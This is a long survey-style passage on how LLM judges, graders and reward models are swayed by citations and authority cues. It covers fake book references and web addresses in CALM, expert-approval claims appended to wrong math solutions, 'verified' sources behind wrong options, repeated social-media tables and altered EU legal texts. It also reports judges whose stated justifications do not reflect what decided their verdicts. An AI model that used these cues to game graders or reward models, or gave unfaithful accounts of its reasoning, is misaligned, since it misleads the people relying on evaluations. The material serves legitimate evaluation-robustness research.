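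How much a citation's accuracy matters to a user depends on the task. Only 19.3% of Search Arena requests were for a specific fact, and others asked for poems, recommendations or help with software. Someone who wants a funny poem has little reason to care whether a citation fits. A researcher who asks about recent work on a subject wants the papers themselves, so a wrong citation makes the answer noticeably worse. Even within Search Arena, the number of citations had the largest effect on votes for analysis requests and no significant effect for practical guidance.

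How the sites supply sources probably matters too. On Search Arena, a long list of citations can be a sign that a model searched more thoroughly. Perplexity's sonar-pro model won 63.9% of its comparisons when set to retrieve more web content and 57.6% at the medium setting, but the same change made no significant difference for GPT-4o. On SciArena, both models have the same passages, so a longer list is little evidence of a better search. SciArena's example answers also name authors and years in the text, which gives an expert more information than a bare link. Format alone is a weak explanation, though, because changing to a standard format had so little effect on Search Arena.

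Part of the gap may come from the labels. Merging contradicting citations with irrelevant ones would give a negative coefficient if researchers penalized contradictions and ignored the rest, but the penalty would have to be heavy unless contradictions are common. Also, o4-mini saw the entire answer when it judged a citation. If an answer was muddled or misdescribed its papers, o4-mini would mark more citations as bad, and researchers would vote against the answer for the same faults. In a sample of 100 comparisons with poor answers, conflict with the cited papers was one of the five most common faults. The researchers may have been judging how well the answer described the literature, and the citation labels may simply have reflected that.

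The task and the shared passages seem to me to explain at least as much as expertise does.

Having experts vote on an open web search site, or members of the public vote on SciArena, would be a better test than either current data set.

### What the votes cannot establish

Miroyan and colleagues call their analysis "purely correlational", although they say in their abstract that the number of citations influences preferences. Their regression does rule out some other explanations for the link. It estimates a separate strength for each model, so the citation coefficient doesn't just reflect better models citing more. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying, cited fewer sources than similar models without reasoning and generally ranked higher. The two replies being compared also answer the same question, so the coefficient doesn't reflect some questions attracting more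 citations than others.

Even for the same question, a model that happens to find better pages will probably cite more of them and also write a better reply. LMSYS gives the same warning about length, since an answer that explains its reasoning may be both longer and better.

Length is a particular problem for the result on irrelevant citations, because longer replies make more claims and so tend to have more citations of every kind, and voters like longer replies. In describing this regression, Miroyan and colleagues mention only the three citation counts, not length. In an earlier analysis of 7,000 votes, they did control for length and type of source, and the number of citations still had a significant effect, but they tested only the total, not irrelevant citations separately.

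Another of their tests suggests that search improves some replies even without visible citations. They entered Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search on the general chat site and hid the search version's citations. Voters preferred the search version for factual lookups, where it tended to give more precise dates and figures. Over all 544 comparisons the difference was not significant, with 143 votes for the search version, 156 for the version without it and 245 ties. On factual questions, some of the apparent preference for citations may therefore be a preference for the details that come with them.

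The votes also don't show whether the winning reply was right. On 500 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini with search answered 91.2% correctly and Perplexity's sonar-reasoning-pro answered 91.8%. On Search Arena, gpt-4o-mini with search won 29.3% of its comparisons and sonar-reasoning-pro won 66.6%. Voters were rewarding something other than accuracy on simple facts, perhaps better analysis, longer replies or more sources. OpenAI's models cited the fewest sources, 2 to 2.5 per reply in the early data.

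Neither analysis records whether voters opened the links before voting. A positive coefficient for irrelevant citations could come from voters who never opened them, or from voters who did and thought the pages were close enough to the claims. Researchers could settle whether citations cause people to vote for an answer by keeping its text fixed, adding or removing citations at random, and collecting votes. In 2024, LMSYS proposed randomized trials of this kind for length and formatting.

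## Model judges shown an invented reference

Search Arena lacks an experiment that changes only an answer's citations, but such an experiment is easy to run on model judges. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran one in *Justice or Prejudice?* as part of CALM, a set of tests for 12 biases in such judges. They tested six judges, all since superseded: ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 from Anthropic, GLM-4 from Zhipu AI and Qwen2 from Alibaba.

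### The authority test in CALM

The judge picks the better of two answers to a question. Its instructions list criteria such as accuracy, depth and detail, and include a warning against being swayed by the order or length of the answers, but don't mention references. GPT-4-Turbo then generates a fake source, the researchers add it in brackets to the end of one answer, and the judge chooses again.

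The invented source is a book reference, a quotation or a web address. The book reference has a random surname and initial, a year, a title that suits the topic and a page number. In one example, page 143 of a book on decimal comparison by "Patel, R." is cited for the claim that 3.11 is larger than 3.8. The "quotation" is a line crediting a famous politician or scientist in an interview on the topic, with no quoted words, so the answer itself reads like that person's statement. The web address is made of keywords. The published prompts build each source from the question, so it would fit the other answer just as well.

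Ye and colleagues compare the robustness rate with the consistency rate. For each pair of answers *i* in a set *D*, let *y* be the judge's first choice, *ŷ* its choice after the reference goes in, and *y*′ its choice when it sees the original pair again. Then

robustness rate = (number of pairs where *y* = *ŷ*) ÷ |*D*|

consistency rate = (number of pairs where *y* = *y*′) ÷ |*D*|

Suppose a judge grades five pairs and chooses A, B, A, A, B. With a reference added, it chooses A, A, B, A, B, which matches its first choices in three places, so its robustness rate is 60%. Asked again with nothing changed, it chooses A, B, A, B, B, which matches in four, so its consistency rate is 80%. The judge changed one choice in five even without the reference, so the 20-point gap between the rates is the extra change that came with the reference.

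For ChatGPT the rates were 66.2% and 90.6%. Out of 150 pairs, it kept about 99 choices when one answer gained a fake source, and would have kept about 136 if it had only been asked again. The other judges changed less:

| Judge | Same choice, nothing changed | Book | Quotation | Web address | Average with a fake source | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 62.8% | 66.0% | 70.0% | 66.2% | 24.4 |
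| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 80.0% | 74.7% | 81.3% | 78.7% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2 | 90.4% | 78.5% | 74.5% | 80.5% | 77.9% | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 76.5% | 75.8% | 86.6% | 79.6% | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 85.6% | 85.6% | 88.4% | 86.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 85.5% | 84.6% | 1.0 |

Web addresses changed the fewest choices for all six judges. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because addresses are short and models see many of them. An address also names no author or expert, and one made of keywords may look fake. The differences are small, though, except for GLM-4. For GPT-4o, books changed only two more choices than web addresses did, out of 150 pairs.

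### What the gap can hide

The test used 150 pairs for the fake sources but took the consistency rate from a larger set of 439. With these sample sizes, each gap has a margin of error of roughly 6 to 8 points. ChatGPT, GPT-4o and Qwen2 clearly changed more choices when a reference was added, GLM-4 probably did, and the gaps for Claude 3.5 and GPT-4-Turbo could be due to chance. If the 150 pairs included a higher share of closely matched pairs than the full set, the judges would have been less consistent on them even without a reference, and the gaps would overstate the effect of the references.

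A more serious problem is that the robustness rate counts changes in either direction. Suppose a judge prefers a certain answer in 40 of 100 pairs. When it judges the unchanged pairs again, chance moves seven choices towards that answer and seven away, so the answer still wins 40 times and the consistency rate is 86%. If adding a reference to the answer moves 15 choices towards it and none away, the robustness rate is 85%, only one point lower, but the answer wins 55 times instead of 40.

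GPT-4-Turbo's actual rates are almost the same as these, so its small gap doesn't show that it ignored the references. It was also the least consistent of the six, so random changes could most easily mask a real effect in its results. Comparing how often the same answer won before and after the reference was added would have shown whether the reference had an effect.

The opposite error is possible too, because some changes may have gone against the reference. The 439 pairs come from preference datasets that developers use in post-training, including one on programming and one of role-play. A made-up textbook at the end of a role-play reply is out of place, so it is reasonable for a judge to mark the reply down for it. In most of these pairs neither answer is known to be false, so a changed choice isn't necessarily a mistake. Ye and colleagues suspect that judges change their choices more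 often on these pairs than on factual questions because the two answers are closer in quality.

### Praise for the fake source

Ye and colleagues report that CALM's judges openly favored answers with citations, even fake ones, when explaining their choices. In the published example, the question is whether extreme poverty has risen or fallen in recent decades. Both answers correctly say that it has fallen, but one discusses why people get this wrong and the other gives World Bank figures. ChatGPT at first preferred the discussion. After the researchers added a fake web address to the answer with the figures, ChatGPT preferred that answer and praised it for "citing specific statistics from the World Bank".

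The researchers think ChatGPT used the fake reference to justify its choice. But the World Bank figures were in the answer from the start, and ChatGPT had already mentioned them in its first explanation. Its new explanation doesn't refer to the address. ChatGPT also changed about 9% of its choices when nothing had changed, so this change might have been chance.

A judge's explanation isn't a reliable record of what influenced its verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave judges pairs of summaries and changed only the labels, for example by swapping which summary was credited to a language model or by adding a credible-looking but uninformative badge. The judges substantially adapted their justifications to these labels and badges. So whether an explanation praises a source or doesn't mention it is weak evidence of whether the source decided the verdict.

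Ye and colleagues also tested whether models could detect the cue in advance. They showed GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 the whole judging prompt, with a list of eight biases and their definitions, and asked which was present. Both models correctly named authority bias in 84% of cases. The result is promising, but the prompt told the models that the researchers were testing for biases and defined authority bias for them. The reported rates don't include how often the models would flag an answer with a genuine reference or no reference. Claude 3.5 never said that a prompt contained no bias, for any of the eight types, so it may well have raised false alarms.

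### Counting only the judgments that were right

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems with a newer benchmark, JudgeBiasBench. The researchers start from pairs of answers with recorded human preferences. For the authority test, one Gemini model rewrites both answers, removing references and similar cues from the better answer and adding them to the worse one. A stronger Gemini model then judges the rewritten pair, and the researchers discard the pair if that model picks the worse answer. This left 380 of 500 pairs.

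Their measure, the bias sensitivity rate, is

(pairs the judge got right before the rewriting and wrong after it) ÷ (pairs it got right before)

If a judge picks the better answer in 300 pairs and 30 of those choices flip after the rewriting, the rate is 10%. Unlike CALM's robustness rate, it counts only changes towards the worse answer. But it has no equivalent of the consistency rate, so if a judge varies from run to run, it includes some choices that would have changed anyway.

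The benchmark covers both reward models and judges that write out a verdict. These are the rates for the authority test alone:

| Kind of judge | Right choices lost when the worse answer gained references |
|---|---|
| General models asked to judge | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 3.1%, o4-mini 5.6%, Kimi K2 5.8%, DeepSeek-R1 10.6%, Qwen3-8B 12.9%, Qwen2.5-7B 20.9%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 28.2% |
| Models that developers tuned to write verdicts | Selene Mini 21.6%, JudgeLM 28.9%, Auto-J 42.4%, Prometheus 62.5% |
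| Reward models | Skywork V2 3.5% and 3.6% (two versions), Llama-3.1 Instruct 6.3%, older Skywork 6.6%, Tulu 3 9.8%, Llama-3.1 Base 11.7%, GRM 12.4% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo did badly again, while the best general models from 2025 rarely switched from a right choice to a wrong one. The specialized judges, small models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, did worst. Zhou and colleagues think tuning may have taught them to rely on superficial features. For five of the seven reward models, references had less influence than any of the other eight cues tested, such as length or neat formatting. References made the newer Skywork models abandon only about 3.5% of their right choices, but formatting made them abandon more than 20%.

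Reward models normally give the same text the same score, so random variation can't explain their losses. Their low rates may still understate the problem, because post-training uses the score itself, and a reference can raise a bad answer's score without making it the winner. Across all the biases together, the rewriting cut the better answer's average lead by 36% to 45% for the four non-Skywork Llama-based reward models. Zhou and colleagues don't break down this figure by bias, and the authority test probably contributed less than an equal share.

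Two design choices push the results in opposite directions. Discarding pairs in which the strong Gemini model preferred the worse answer removes the cases where references are most persuasive, so the benchmark is easier than real grading. Removing references from the better answer, however, may make it less useful, so a judge that then marks it down could be reacting to a real loss of quality. Two human reviewers did find that the original order of quality held in all 12 authority pairs they checked.

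### Training judges to resist

Zhou and colleagues also tried to train the biases out. They had GPT-4o write additional wrong answers that prominently display a cue, such as an answer with a subtle error and an impressive source. They trained verdict-writing judges by reinforcement learning, with one point for each correct verdict, and trained reward models to score the good answer above both the ordinary bad answer and the ones with prominent cues.

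Averaged over all the biases, a judge built on Qwen2.5-7B lost 10.8% of its right choices after this training, compared with 26.9% before it and 20.7% after the same training without the dressed-up answers. Two reward models lost 12.2% and 9.3%, compared with 33.3% and 31.2% after ordinary training. Results on general tests of judging were mixed. On one of them, JudgeBench, the three judges scored 2.6 to 4 points lower than similar judges trained without the dressed-up answers.

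The improvement may partly be a new bias. Before training, the Qwen judge picked the better answer in 71.8% of the original pairs and 61.4% of the rewritten ones. After training, the figures were 72.1% and 77.4%. Both reward models also did better on rewritten pairs than on original ones (80.5% against 75.5%, and 83.7% against 77.2%).

A judge that ignored the cues would do about equally well on both versions. A judge that had learned to treat a prominent reference as a sign of a bad answer would do better on the rewritten pairs, where the worse answer always has the references. The training would encourage this, since every rewritten answer in it is wrong. Discarding the pairs that the strong Gemini model misjudged might also explain part of the rise, because it makes the rewritten pairs easier. Testing the trained judges on pairs where the better answer has the references would show which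 explanation is right. This matters in practice because a judge that penalizes references would mark down well-sourced answers.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

A reasoning model's long chain of thought might help it notice that a reference proves nothing. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* by comparing related models, including DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length. Another, R1-70b, is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 that DeepSeek tuned to reason like R1. The researchers attached authoritative-sounding statements to wrong answers and measured how often each model still picked the right answer.

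On multiple-choice exam questions with ten options, the models' accuracy changed as follows:

| Judge | Reasons at length | Math | Chemistry | History | Psychology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | −27 points | −31 | −18 | −12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | −3 | −13 | −17 | −12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | −12 | −20 | −17 | −6 |
| R1-70b | Yes | −19 | −2 | −32 | −26 |
| GPT-4o | No | −10 | −15 | +1 | −2 |

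R1 resisted the invented reference much better than V3 in math and chemistry, but no better in history or psychology. This makes sense if reasoning helps mainly when the judge can work out the answer for itself. R1 answered 94% of the math questions correctly before any cue was added and 91% after. In history it has to rely on what it remembers, and longer reasoning doesn't supply missing facts. R1-70b did worse than the ordinary Llama model in three of the four subjects, so learning to reason at length is not enough alone to protect a judge.

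Wang and colleagues examined R1's reasoning on one chemistry question to see how the cue worked. R1 first reached the right answer, then became less confident when it considered the authoritative claim, and switched. In such a case, a longer chain of thought gives the judge another chance to abandon a correct answer.

The researchers also tested four collections of preference pairs, where the cues did little harm. On one of them, average accuracy rose from 66% to 74% when they added the authority cue to the wrong answers. Chance is a more likely explanation than theirs, which is that a citation prompts the model to check the claim more carefully. Without any cue, V3's accuracy on this collection was 54% in this experiment and 70% in their experiment on majority opinion, and GPT-4o's was 66% and 76%. Since accuracy without a cue differed by 10 to 16 points between experiments, an 8-point rise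 is too small to show that the cue helped. The exam questions have the same problem (R1-70b's starting accuracy in math was 57% in one experiment and 37% in another), so only the largest differences in the table deserve much weight.

JudgeBiasBench doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from that of other strengths either. Zhou and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning reduces bias, which may be true on average. On references alone, however, Kimi K2, which answers without extended reasoning, lost 5.8% of its right choices, compared with 5.6% for o4-mini and 10.6% for DeepSeek-R1, which both reason at length. The two Skywork V2 reward models, which don't reason in words, lost about 3.5%.

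### Stronger judges and a warning

More recent models can still be fooled. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 on 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Each question came with a right answer and a wrong one. Another model added invented studies, institutions and scholarly jargon to the wrong answer and left the right one plain. The judges reasoned as they normally would by default, and the researchers compared three ways of asking them:

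| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Warned about false authority | Asked to criticize its own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% right | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

With the ordinary prompt, Gemma did about as well as chance. The researchers don't report how the judges did on these questions without the fake sources, but another of their tests allows a rough comparison. It also uses TruthfulQA, with the wrong answer worded confidently and the right one worded hesitantly. In that test, Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly 99.0% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 92.4% and Gemma 92.8%. If the questions were about equally hard, the invented evidence lowered accuracy by around 20 points for Claude and gpt-oss and about 42 for Gemma. For all three judges, it was the most damaging of the seven cues the researchers tried.

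This looks very different from JudgeBiasBench, where an older Claude model lost only 3.1% of its correct choices. JudgeBiasBench had already discarded the pairs that misled a strong model. Its pairs were also ordinary requests, whereas the wrong answers in TruthfulQA are usually things many people believe, and an invented study makes them even more plausible. Nobody has run the same judge on both sets, so it isn't clear how much each difference matters.

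Claude Opus 4.6 chose wrongly 106 times with the ordinary prompt. A warning corrected 62 of these choices, and asking the model to criticize its own judgment corrected 28. When self-criticism failed, the model typically recognized that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still declared its original judgment unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. This casts doubt on detection rates like CALM's 84%, because a judge can identify an invented source and still choose the answer that cites it.

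Telling the model judge which bias to look for also helps. When the researchers asked Claude to look for systematic bias without naming a specific one, its accuracy rose only from 78.8% to 80.8%.

The warning has the same weakness as the training in JudgeBiasBench. Every reference in this test belongs to a wrong answer, so a judge that always chose the answer without references would score 100%. The results show that a warned judge gives invented evidence less weight, but not whether it would still give genuine references appropriate weight.

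## Named experts and institutions in place of evidence

A grader could try to look up the fake references in CALM. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested whether a wrong answer gets a better mark when it comes with a claim of expert approval but no reference to check.

### Expert approval on wrong solutions

The researchers took up to 100 mathematics problems from each of six benchmarks (MATH, MathQA, MMLU, AMC, GSM8K and SVAMP), including all 40 from AMC. The problems range from elementary arithmetic to college level. GPT-4o wrote a solution to each problem with deliberate mistakes in the arithmetic, logic or notation. Fourteen model judges scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without a short persuasive statement added. The mathematics was equally wrong in both versions, so any gain in score was an error by the judge.

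Hwang and colleagues tried seven kinds of appeal. The authority appeal was a claim that a mathematics expert had checked the solution. Four others were claims that the judge had given similar work high marks before (consistency), that most people agreed, that the writer's effort deserved fair treatment in return (reciprocity), and that approval suited the judge's nature as a logical model (identity). The last two were flattery and pity.

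For four of the judges, the authority appeal raised the average score in 18 of the 24 combinations of judge and benchmark. The researchers report an average gain of 2.49% in those 18, second to consistency at 3.55%. Including the six combinations in which the score fell lowers the average gain from authority to about 1.5%, or 0.05 points on the five-point scale, and moves authority to fourth, behind consistency, reciprocity and identity.

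The judges scored wrong solutions generously even without an appeal to authority. Average scores out of 5 ranged from 2.58 to 3.29 for GPT-4o, depending on the benchmark, and from 3.88 to 4.40 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some credit was legitimate, because the instructions asked for clarity and completeness as well as correctness. But giving a wrong solution 4 out of 5 is a more serious failure than being swayed by a reference to an expert.

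Hwang and colleagues conclude that larger judges aren't substantially harder to persuade. They counted successes across all seven appeals, and on that count Llama 3.1 70B did worse than the 8B version and GPT-4o worse than GPT-4o mini. Their scores for the authority appeal alone look different. These are the average changes over the six benchmarks:

| Family | Change in score when an expert supposedly approved |
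|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1B +8.6%, 3B +5.4%, 7B +3.4%, 14B +1.4%, 72B +0.9% |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1B +12.0%, 8B −4.5%, 70B +0.3% |
| GPT | GPT-3.5 Turbo +4.6%, GPT-4o mini −2.7%, GPT-4o −1.0% |

In the Qwen family, the effect shrinks steadily as the models get larger. The figure for the smallest Llama model comes mostly from a 53% jump on the 40 AMC problems. GPT-4o mini gave solutions lower scores on all six benchmarks when they claimed an expert's approval, which may be sensible, since the claim came from the solution being graded. The experiment had no neutral sentence as a control, but appeals to pity raised scores in only 7 of 24 combinations, so extra text alone doesn't seem to raise scores.

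Combining two appeals had a larger effect than using either alone. For Qwen2.5 14B, authority added 1.4% and consistency 2.4%, while the combination added about 7%. The researchers also had this judge compare pairs of solutions to 100 MATH problems. When one solution in each pair claimed an expert's approval, its share of wins rose from 36% to 41%, mostly because the judge declared fewer ties. With only 100 problems, the increase could be due to chance.

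Warning the judge to ignore persuasion attempts and grade only the solution partly helped. With the same judge on MATH, the warning weakened the effect of appeals to consistency and pity, but not identity or reciprocity. Asking the judge to reason before scoring tended to increase score inflation because the persuasive language carried over into the reasoning. Yin and colleagues' warning, which named false authority, worked better.

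### A named source behind a wrong option

In the next experiments, the cue is a source's supposed verdict, and the model answers a question instead of grading someone else's answer. The tasks are similar because a judge has to decide which answer is right before it can mark one. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, tested four models on 5,000 multiple-choice questions, 1,000 each in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. Each question appeared in 11 versions, for a total of 220,000 answers.

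One version was the plain question. Another added an irrelevant sentence as a control. In seven versions, a sentence attributed the same wrong option to an expert, to most people, to another AI, to a student, or to a source that was supposedly right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. In the last two, an expert or most people chose the right option. Ravikiran and Vohra then calculated

switching rate = (questions answered correctly without a cue, then with the named wrong option) ÷ (questions answered correctly without a cue, then with any valid option)

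Like the measure that Zhou and colleagues used, this rate counts only changes towards the answer with the cue.

Overall, the expert cue had a switching rate of 41.1%, compared with 12.5% for the majority cue. The models differed widely:

| Model | Right without a cue | Expert | Most people | Another AI | Student | Source "right 20% of the time" | Source "right 90% of the time" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
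| GPT-5.4 | 46.0% | 17.0% | 9.1% | 7.0% | 7.4% | 7.4% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.0% | 37.0% | 12.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% | 2.6% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.2% | 37.0% | 20.4% | 18.1% | 34.7% | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 59.4% | 66.0% | 9.1% | 11.1% | 14.5% | 1.3% | 58.6% |

Gemma answered the most questions correctly and most often switched from a correct answer to an expert's. The figures for students are less comparable because the student "guessed" an option while the other sources "chose" one.

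Models would sometimes switch answers even without a cited source. The irrelevant sentence barely changed average accuracy (49.9%, against 49.2% for the plain question), but the researchers don't report how often it moved a model to the particular wrong option. Small rates such as Claude's 1.3% may therefore be noise, though the expert rates are too large for that. The models also had to reply with a single letter, with extended reasoning switched off, so a judge that reasons before answering might behave differently.

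Switching was more common in most of the Indian languages than in English. Claude's rate, pooled over the expert, majority, AI and student cues, was 3.8% in English, 5.1% in Hindi and between 20% and 24% in the other three. GPT-5.4 followed this pattern less consistently, switching 11.2% of the time in English but only 5.2% in Hindi. The questions weren't translations of one another, and the Indian-language ones were harder (48% right on average, against 62% in English), so difficulty may explain part of the gap. Within English, models switched on 6.6% of the questions that all three other models got right and on 27.8% of those that none of them did, which suggests that models switch more often when they are less sure of their answers.

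Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, found still higher rates when models answered trivia questions in their own words. A note attributing a wrong answer to a "verified" source overturned 45–88% of previously correct answers in every model tested except Gemini 3.1 Pro, seven of the eight. GPT-5.4's rate was therefore at least 45%, compared with 17% for the expert in Ravikiran and Vohra's study. The different questions may account for some of this gap, but wording clearly matters too. In the five open-weight models, hedged notes changed the fewest answers and "verified" ones the most. A factual note in the same format, with no endorsement, changed at most 2.9%.

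In most of the models, a "verified" source also had more influence than a user who claimed to be an expert. In three of them, Kumar and Chopra identified the pattern of internal activity that a source's endorsement produces, and removing it cut agreement with wrong sources by 65 to 80 percentage points. Removing the pattern for a user's endorsement had far less effect on agreement with sources. A developer who trains a judge not to flatter users therefore can't assume that it will also resist named sources.

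In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) tested 11 models on mathematical, legal and medical questions, using endorsers at four levels of apparent expertise. The more expert the endorser seemed, the more a wrong endorsement lowered accuracy, and the more confident the models were in their wrong answers.

### Institutions against individuals

The cues so far make a source compete with what the model knows. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) invented the facts so that models couldn't rely on prior knowledge. They showed 13 open-weight models two tables about a fictional person, building or product that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and asked for that detail. They attributed the tables to invented government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and social media users, so that a real newspaper's reputation couldn't affect the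 result.

The baseline was the model's choice between the same two tables without sources. If a model gives one version a probability of 50% without sources, and 70% when a government agency supports it and a social media user supports the other, its preference for the government is 20 percentage points. The researchers showed each pair in both orders because many models favor a table based on its position.

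All 13 models favored information with a source over information marked as having none. Taken together, they ranked government above newspapers and newspapers above both kinds of individual, and 11 of the 13 placed both institutions above both individuals. The models also favored sources with higher circulation figures or follower counts. The effect of circulation disappeared when the researchers presented the same numbers as article IDs, so the models weren't just responding to large numbers. Academic titles, which make someone more credible to other people, had only a slight effect.

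Repetition reversed the ranking. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against two identical tables from social media users and measured how far the preference moved from its level without the extra table:

| How the social media version appeared | Average shift | Preferred version |
|---|---|---|
| Two tables from two users | 33.9 points | Social media |
| Two tables from the same user | 30.0 points | Social media |
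| One table that names two users | 6.2 points | Government |

Repeating the text made a large difference, while adding a second user made little. A model that weighed sources would respond more to the second user, because one person saying something twice is no better evidence than saying it once. People make a similar mistake. Schuster and colleagues cite psychological experiments in which a single repetition made statements seem more accurate, sometimes even when people had reason to doubt the source.

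The size of the institutional preference varied. For Gemma 3 4B, the preference for government support was 29.6 points against a table with no source but only 3.4 points against a social media user, so the latter was easy to reverse. Repetition had a 33-point effect in this model, about ten times as large as that 3.4-point preference.

Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore repetition helped but usually didn't restore the original ranking. The researchers then trained Gemma 3 4B to answer as it had before the repetition. Combining that training with a prompt about credibility cut the effect of repetition in the comparison between government and social media sources from 33.2 to 7.2 points, although neither type of source had appeared in that training.

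These models were choosing between tables, not grading essays. If judges behave the same way, an answer that repeats a weakly sourced claim could beat one that cites a better source once.

### Official texts, authentic and altered

A model given only a source's name can't examine the source's reasons. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, tested how models respond to the official document. They built 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union legal act affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Models answered them with no text, with the authentic texts of both acts, and with versions altered to support a wrong option.

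One question asks which rules governed catches of saithe and herring on 30 December 1983. A new regulation had replaced the rules for saithe, while herring stayed under an older one. The altered version adds a clause applying the new regulation to all fishing voyages and moves the herring provisions, so the new rules seem to cover both fish.

The researchers ran the same comparison on medical exam questions:

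| Model | Law, no text | Law, authentic text | Law, altered text | Medicine, no text | Medicine, accurate text | Medicine, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 84.1% | 86.4% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 89.7% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% | 67.3% | 68.1% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 62.6% | 63.7% | 11.9% |

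Most models scored lower with the altered laws than the 25% expected from guessing among four options, even though the prompt included a warning that details in the texts might be incomplete or misleading. Altering just a fifth of the passages lowered GPT-OSS 20B's score from 88.4% with authentic texts to 35.7%.

Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models defer to authority more in law than in medicine, and that larger models defer more. Their results only partly support these claims. Four of the seven models did worse with altered medical texts than with altered laws, and the contrast between the fields comes mainly from the two GPT-OSS models. The larger models scored lower with altered laws but higher with authentic ones. Llama 3.1 8B was misled least by the altered texts but also made the least use of the authentic ones, so some of the apparent deference may be close reading of the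 texts.

The medical passages raise a further doubt. A language model wrote even the accurate ones, so they carried no institution's authority, yet most models followed the altered versions. The models may follow the text they are given, official or not. Testing them on the altered laws without titles and article numbers would show how much the official form adds.

### When deference is reasonable

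In all these experiments the researchers knew that the source was wrong, but the model didn't have that information. Following a source that turns out to be wrong can still be the best choice given the information available. A medical regulator, for instance, has usually seen trial data that a grader hasn't, so its position is evidence about whether a drug works, even for someone who hasn't read its reports.

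How strong the evidence has to be follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose a grader thinks option A is right with probability *p* and spreads the remaining doubt evenly over the other options. A source that is right with probability *r*, and whose mistakes are also spread evenly, picks option B. Then

odds of B against A = [(1 − *p*) × *r*] ÷ [*p* × (1 − *r*)]

However many options there are, the grader should switch from A to B whenever *r* is greater than *p*, meaning that the source is right more often than the grader expects to be on this question. A grader who is 60% sure of A and hears that a 90% reliable source chose B should consider B six times as likely as A. One who is 95% sure should stay with A. The rule assumes that the source and the grader don't tend to make the same mistakes.

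By this standard, the models that looked most robust weren't always the most reasonable. GPT-5.4 gave up only 9.6% of its correct answers to a source described as 90% reliable. That is sensible only if it was more than 90% sure of nearly all the correct answers it kept. It got fewer than half of the questions right, though it may well have been surer of those it got right. Gemma's rate rose from 1.3% to 58.6% as the stated reliability rose from 20% to 90%, which is at least the right direction. Qwen followed the source about a quarter of the time whatever its stated reliability, which can't be right for both low and high reliability.

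In Ravikiran and Vohra's study, the four models' average accuracy was 84.9% when the expert named the right option, 30.0% when the expert named the wrong one, and 49.9% with the irrelevant sentence used as a control. As a rough estimate, the expert cue therefore improves accuracy on average if the experts are right more than about 36% of the time. Real experts should easily exceed that rate, though their mistakes would also be more tempting than the randomly chosen wrong options in the study.

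This assumes that the expert exists and chose that option. If only half of such claims are genuine, and people invent the rest to support wrong answers, then the claimed answer is right only 45% of the time, even when the expert is right 90% of the time. That would still sway a grader who is guessing, but not one who is 60% sure of their own answer. A claim of approval inside an answer deserves even less weight, because the person who wants the marks wrote it.

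The same reasoning applies to Molfetta's altered laws. GPT-OSS 120B answered 62.6% of the questions correctly from memory, 92.5% with authentic texts and 13.4% with altered ones, so relying on the texts is more accurate than relying on memory if at least 62% of them are authentic. A grader can safely assume that of documents from an official database, but has to check a passage of law quoted in an answer by a model that sometimes invents its quotations.

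How a grader should treat a cited authority also depends on the subject. In law, the regulation itself determines the right answer, so the grader needs to check only that the cited text is genuine, still in force and applicable. In mathematics, an expert's approval adds nothing for a judge that can follow the working. A judge as weak as GPT-3.5 Turbo would have good reason to defer to a real mathematician, but Hwang's experiment did not involve one.

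None of these studies shows a model the same claim attributed to a real institution that holds it, a real one that doesn't, and an invented one. A grader that defers for good reasons should give weight only to the first attribution. Ranking kinds of source, as Schuster's models do, isn't enough to tell these cases apart, because a government agency's name adds the same weight whether or not the agency published the claim. Journal titles and famous authors in a citation can mislead in the same way.

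Even a real institution can deserve less trust than an individual. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. They add that lobbyists can capture institutions, and that people whom institutions overlook sometimes know better. They think trusting institutions is generally good, but say that no ranking of sources holds in every context. A judge that always preferred governments and newspapers would therefore sometimes be wrong, even if nobody had forged anything.

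## True and false claims with real and invented citations

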